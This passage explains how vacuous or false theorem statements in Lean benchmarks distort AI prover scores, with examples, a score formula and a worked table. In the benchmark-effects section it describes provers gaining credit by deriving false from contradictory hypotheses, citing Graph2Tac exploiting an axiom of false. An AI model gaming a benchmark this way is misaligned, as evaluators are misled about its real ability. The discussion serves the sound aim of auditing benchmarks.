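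Newer models also make fewer translation errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 graded translations of 227 university-level statements and accepted 83% of those by GPT-6 Astra, 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 21% of its own. Among the two newer models' translations, 54 compiled but were rejected, and a closer review found real errors in only 4 of them. These figures cover every kind of mistranslation, so they don't show how often contradictory hypotheses still occur.

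### Showing that the hypotheses can hold

To rule out a contradiction, the author of a theorem can prove in Lean that some object satisfies all the hypotheses. For the repaired CombiBench problem, one such object is the word that repeats "aab" forever, with $n = 1$ and $N = 3$. Shifting this word by one or two letters changes it, so its smallest period is 3, which is more than $2^1$. This example shows that the hypotheses are consistent for $n = 1$. The author can go further and prove that such a word exists for every $n$.

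For research mathematics this can be a lot of work. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) comes with a Lean formalization written by AI agents, and names vacuity as the most important fault that successful compilation can't rule out. The main theorems would apply to no manifold if the definitions of the geometric objects had no instances. They would also be vacuous if a result that the formalization takes from the literature as a hypothesis were false in its Lean form.

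Constructing known examples in Lean, such as the Wolf spaces, would exclude the first possibility, but nobody has done this yet. The project addressed the second by proving results from the literature in Lean one by one, so that the main theorems no longer had to assume them. This is the better remedy where feasible, since a proved result can't introduce a contradiction. The paper describes its evidence against both forms of vacuity as indirect.

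### Effects on benchmark scores

Contradictory hypotheses can raise a prover's score, because the prover can derive false from them and get credit for a problem it hasn't solved. False statements lower the score, since even a perfect prover can't prove them.

The two faults also look different to the person running the prover. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library on statistical learning theory, several rounds of AI review missed three false statements. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and suggesting ever larger rewrites, until a human constructed counterexamples. Repeated failure to finish a proof is a reason to recheck the statement. With contradictory hypotheses, the only sign may be a suspiciously short proof.

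Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect of unprovable statements on 20 problems with certified faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of them. After the statements were corrected by hand, they solved 3 and 2, respectively. In ProofNet, by contrast, correcting statements that were weaker than their sources lowered the pass rates. Those statements were too easy because they were weak, not because their hypotheses were contradictory, so the experiment doesn't show how much contradictions inflate scores. A prover that exploits contradictions could gain a lot on a dataset that contains them, as Graph2Tac did with an axiom of false.

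A simple calculation shows how the effects combine. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ problems, of which $v$ have contradictory hypotheses and $f$ are false. Let $p$ be the share of sound problems that a prover solves, and $q$ the share of contradictory ones. Then

$$\text{score} - p = \frac{v}{N}\,(q - p) \;-\; \frac{f}{N}\,p$$

With 100 problems, 5 of them contradictory and 10 false, and a prover that finds every contradiction ($q = 1$):

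| Share of sound problems solved | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

The benchmark score is too high for the weak prover and too low for the strong one. For a prover of middling strength, the two kinds of defect nearly cancel, so the score looks right although 15 of the 100 problems are defective. As provers improve, contradictory hypotheses inflate their scores less and false statements lower them more, because a strong prover would probably have solved the corrected problems too. If the 104 false statements in the ProofNet audit all stayed in the benchmark, no prover could score above 263 out of 367, or 71.7%.
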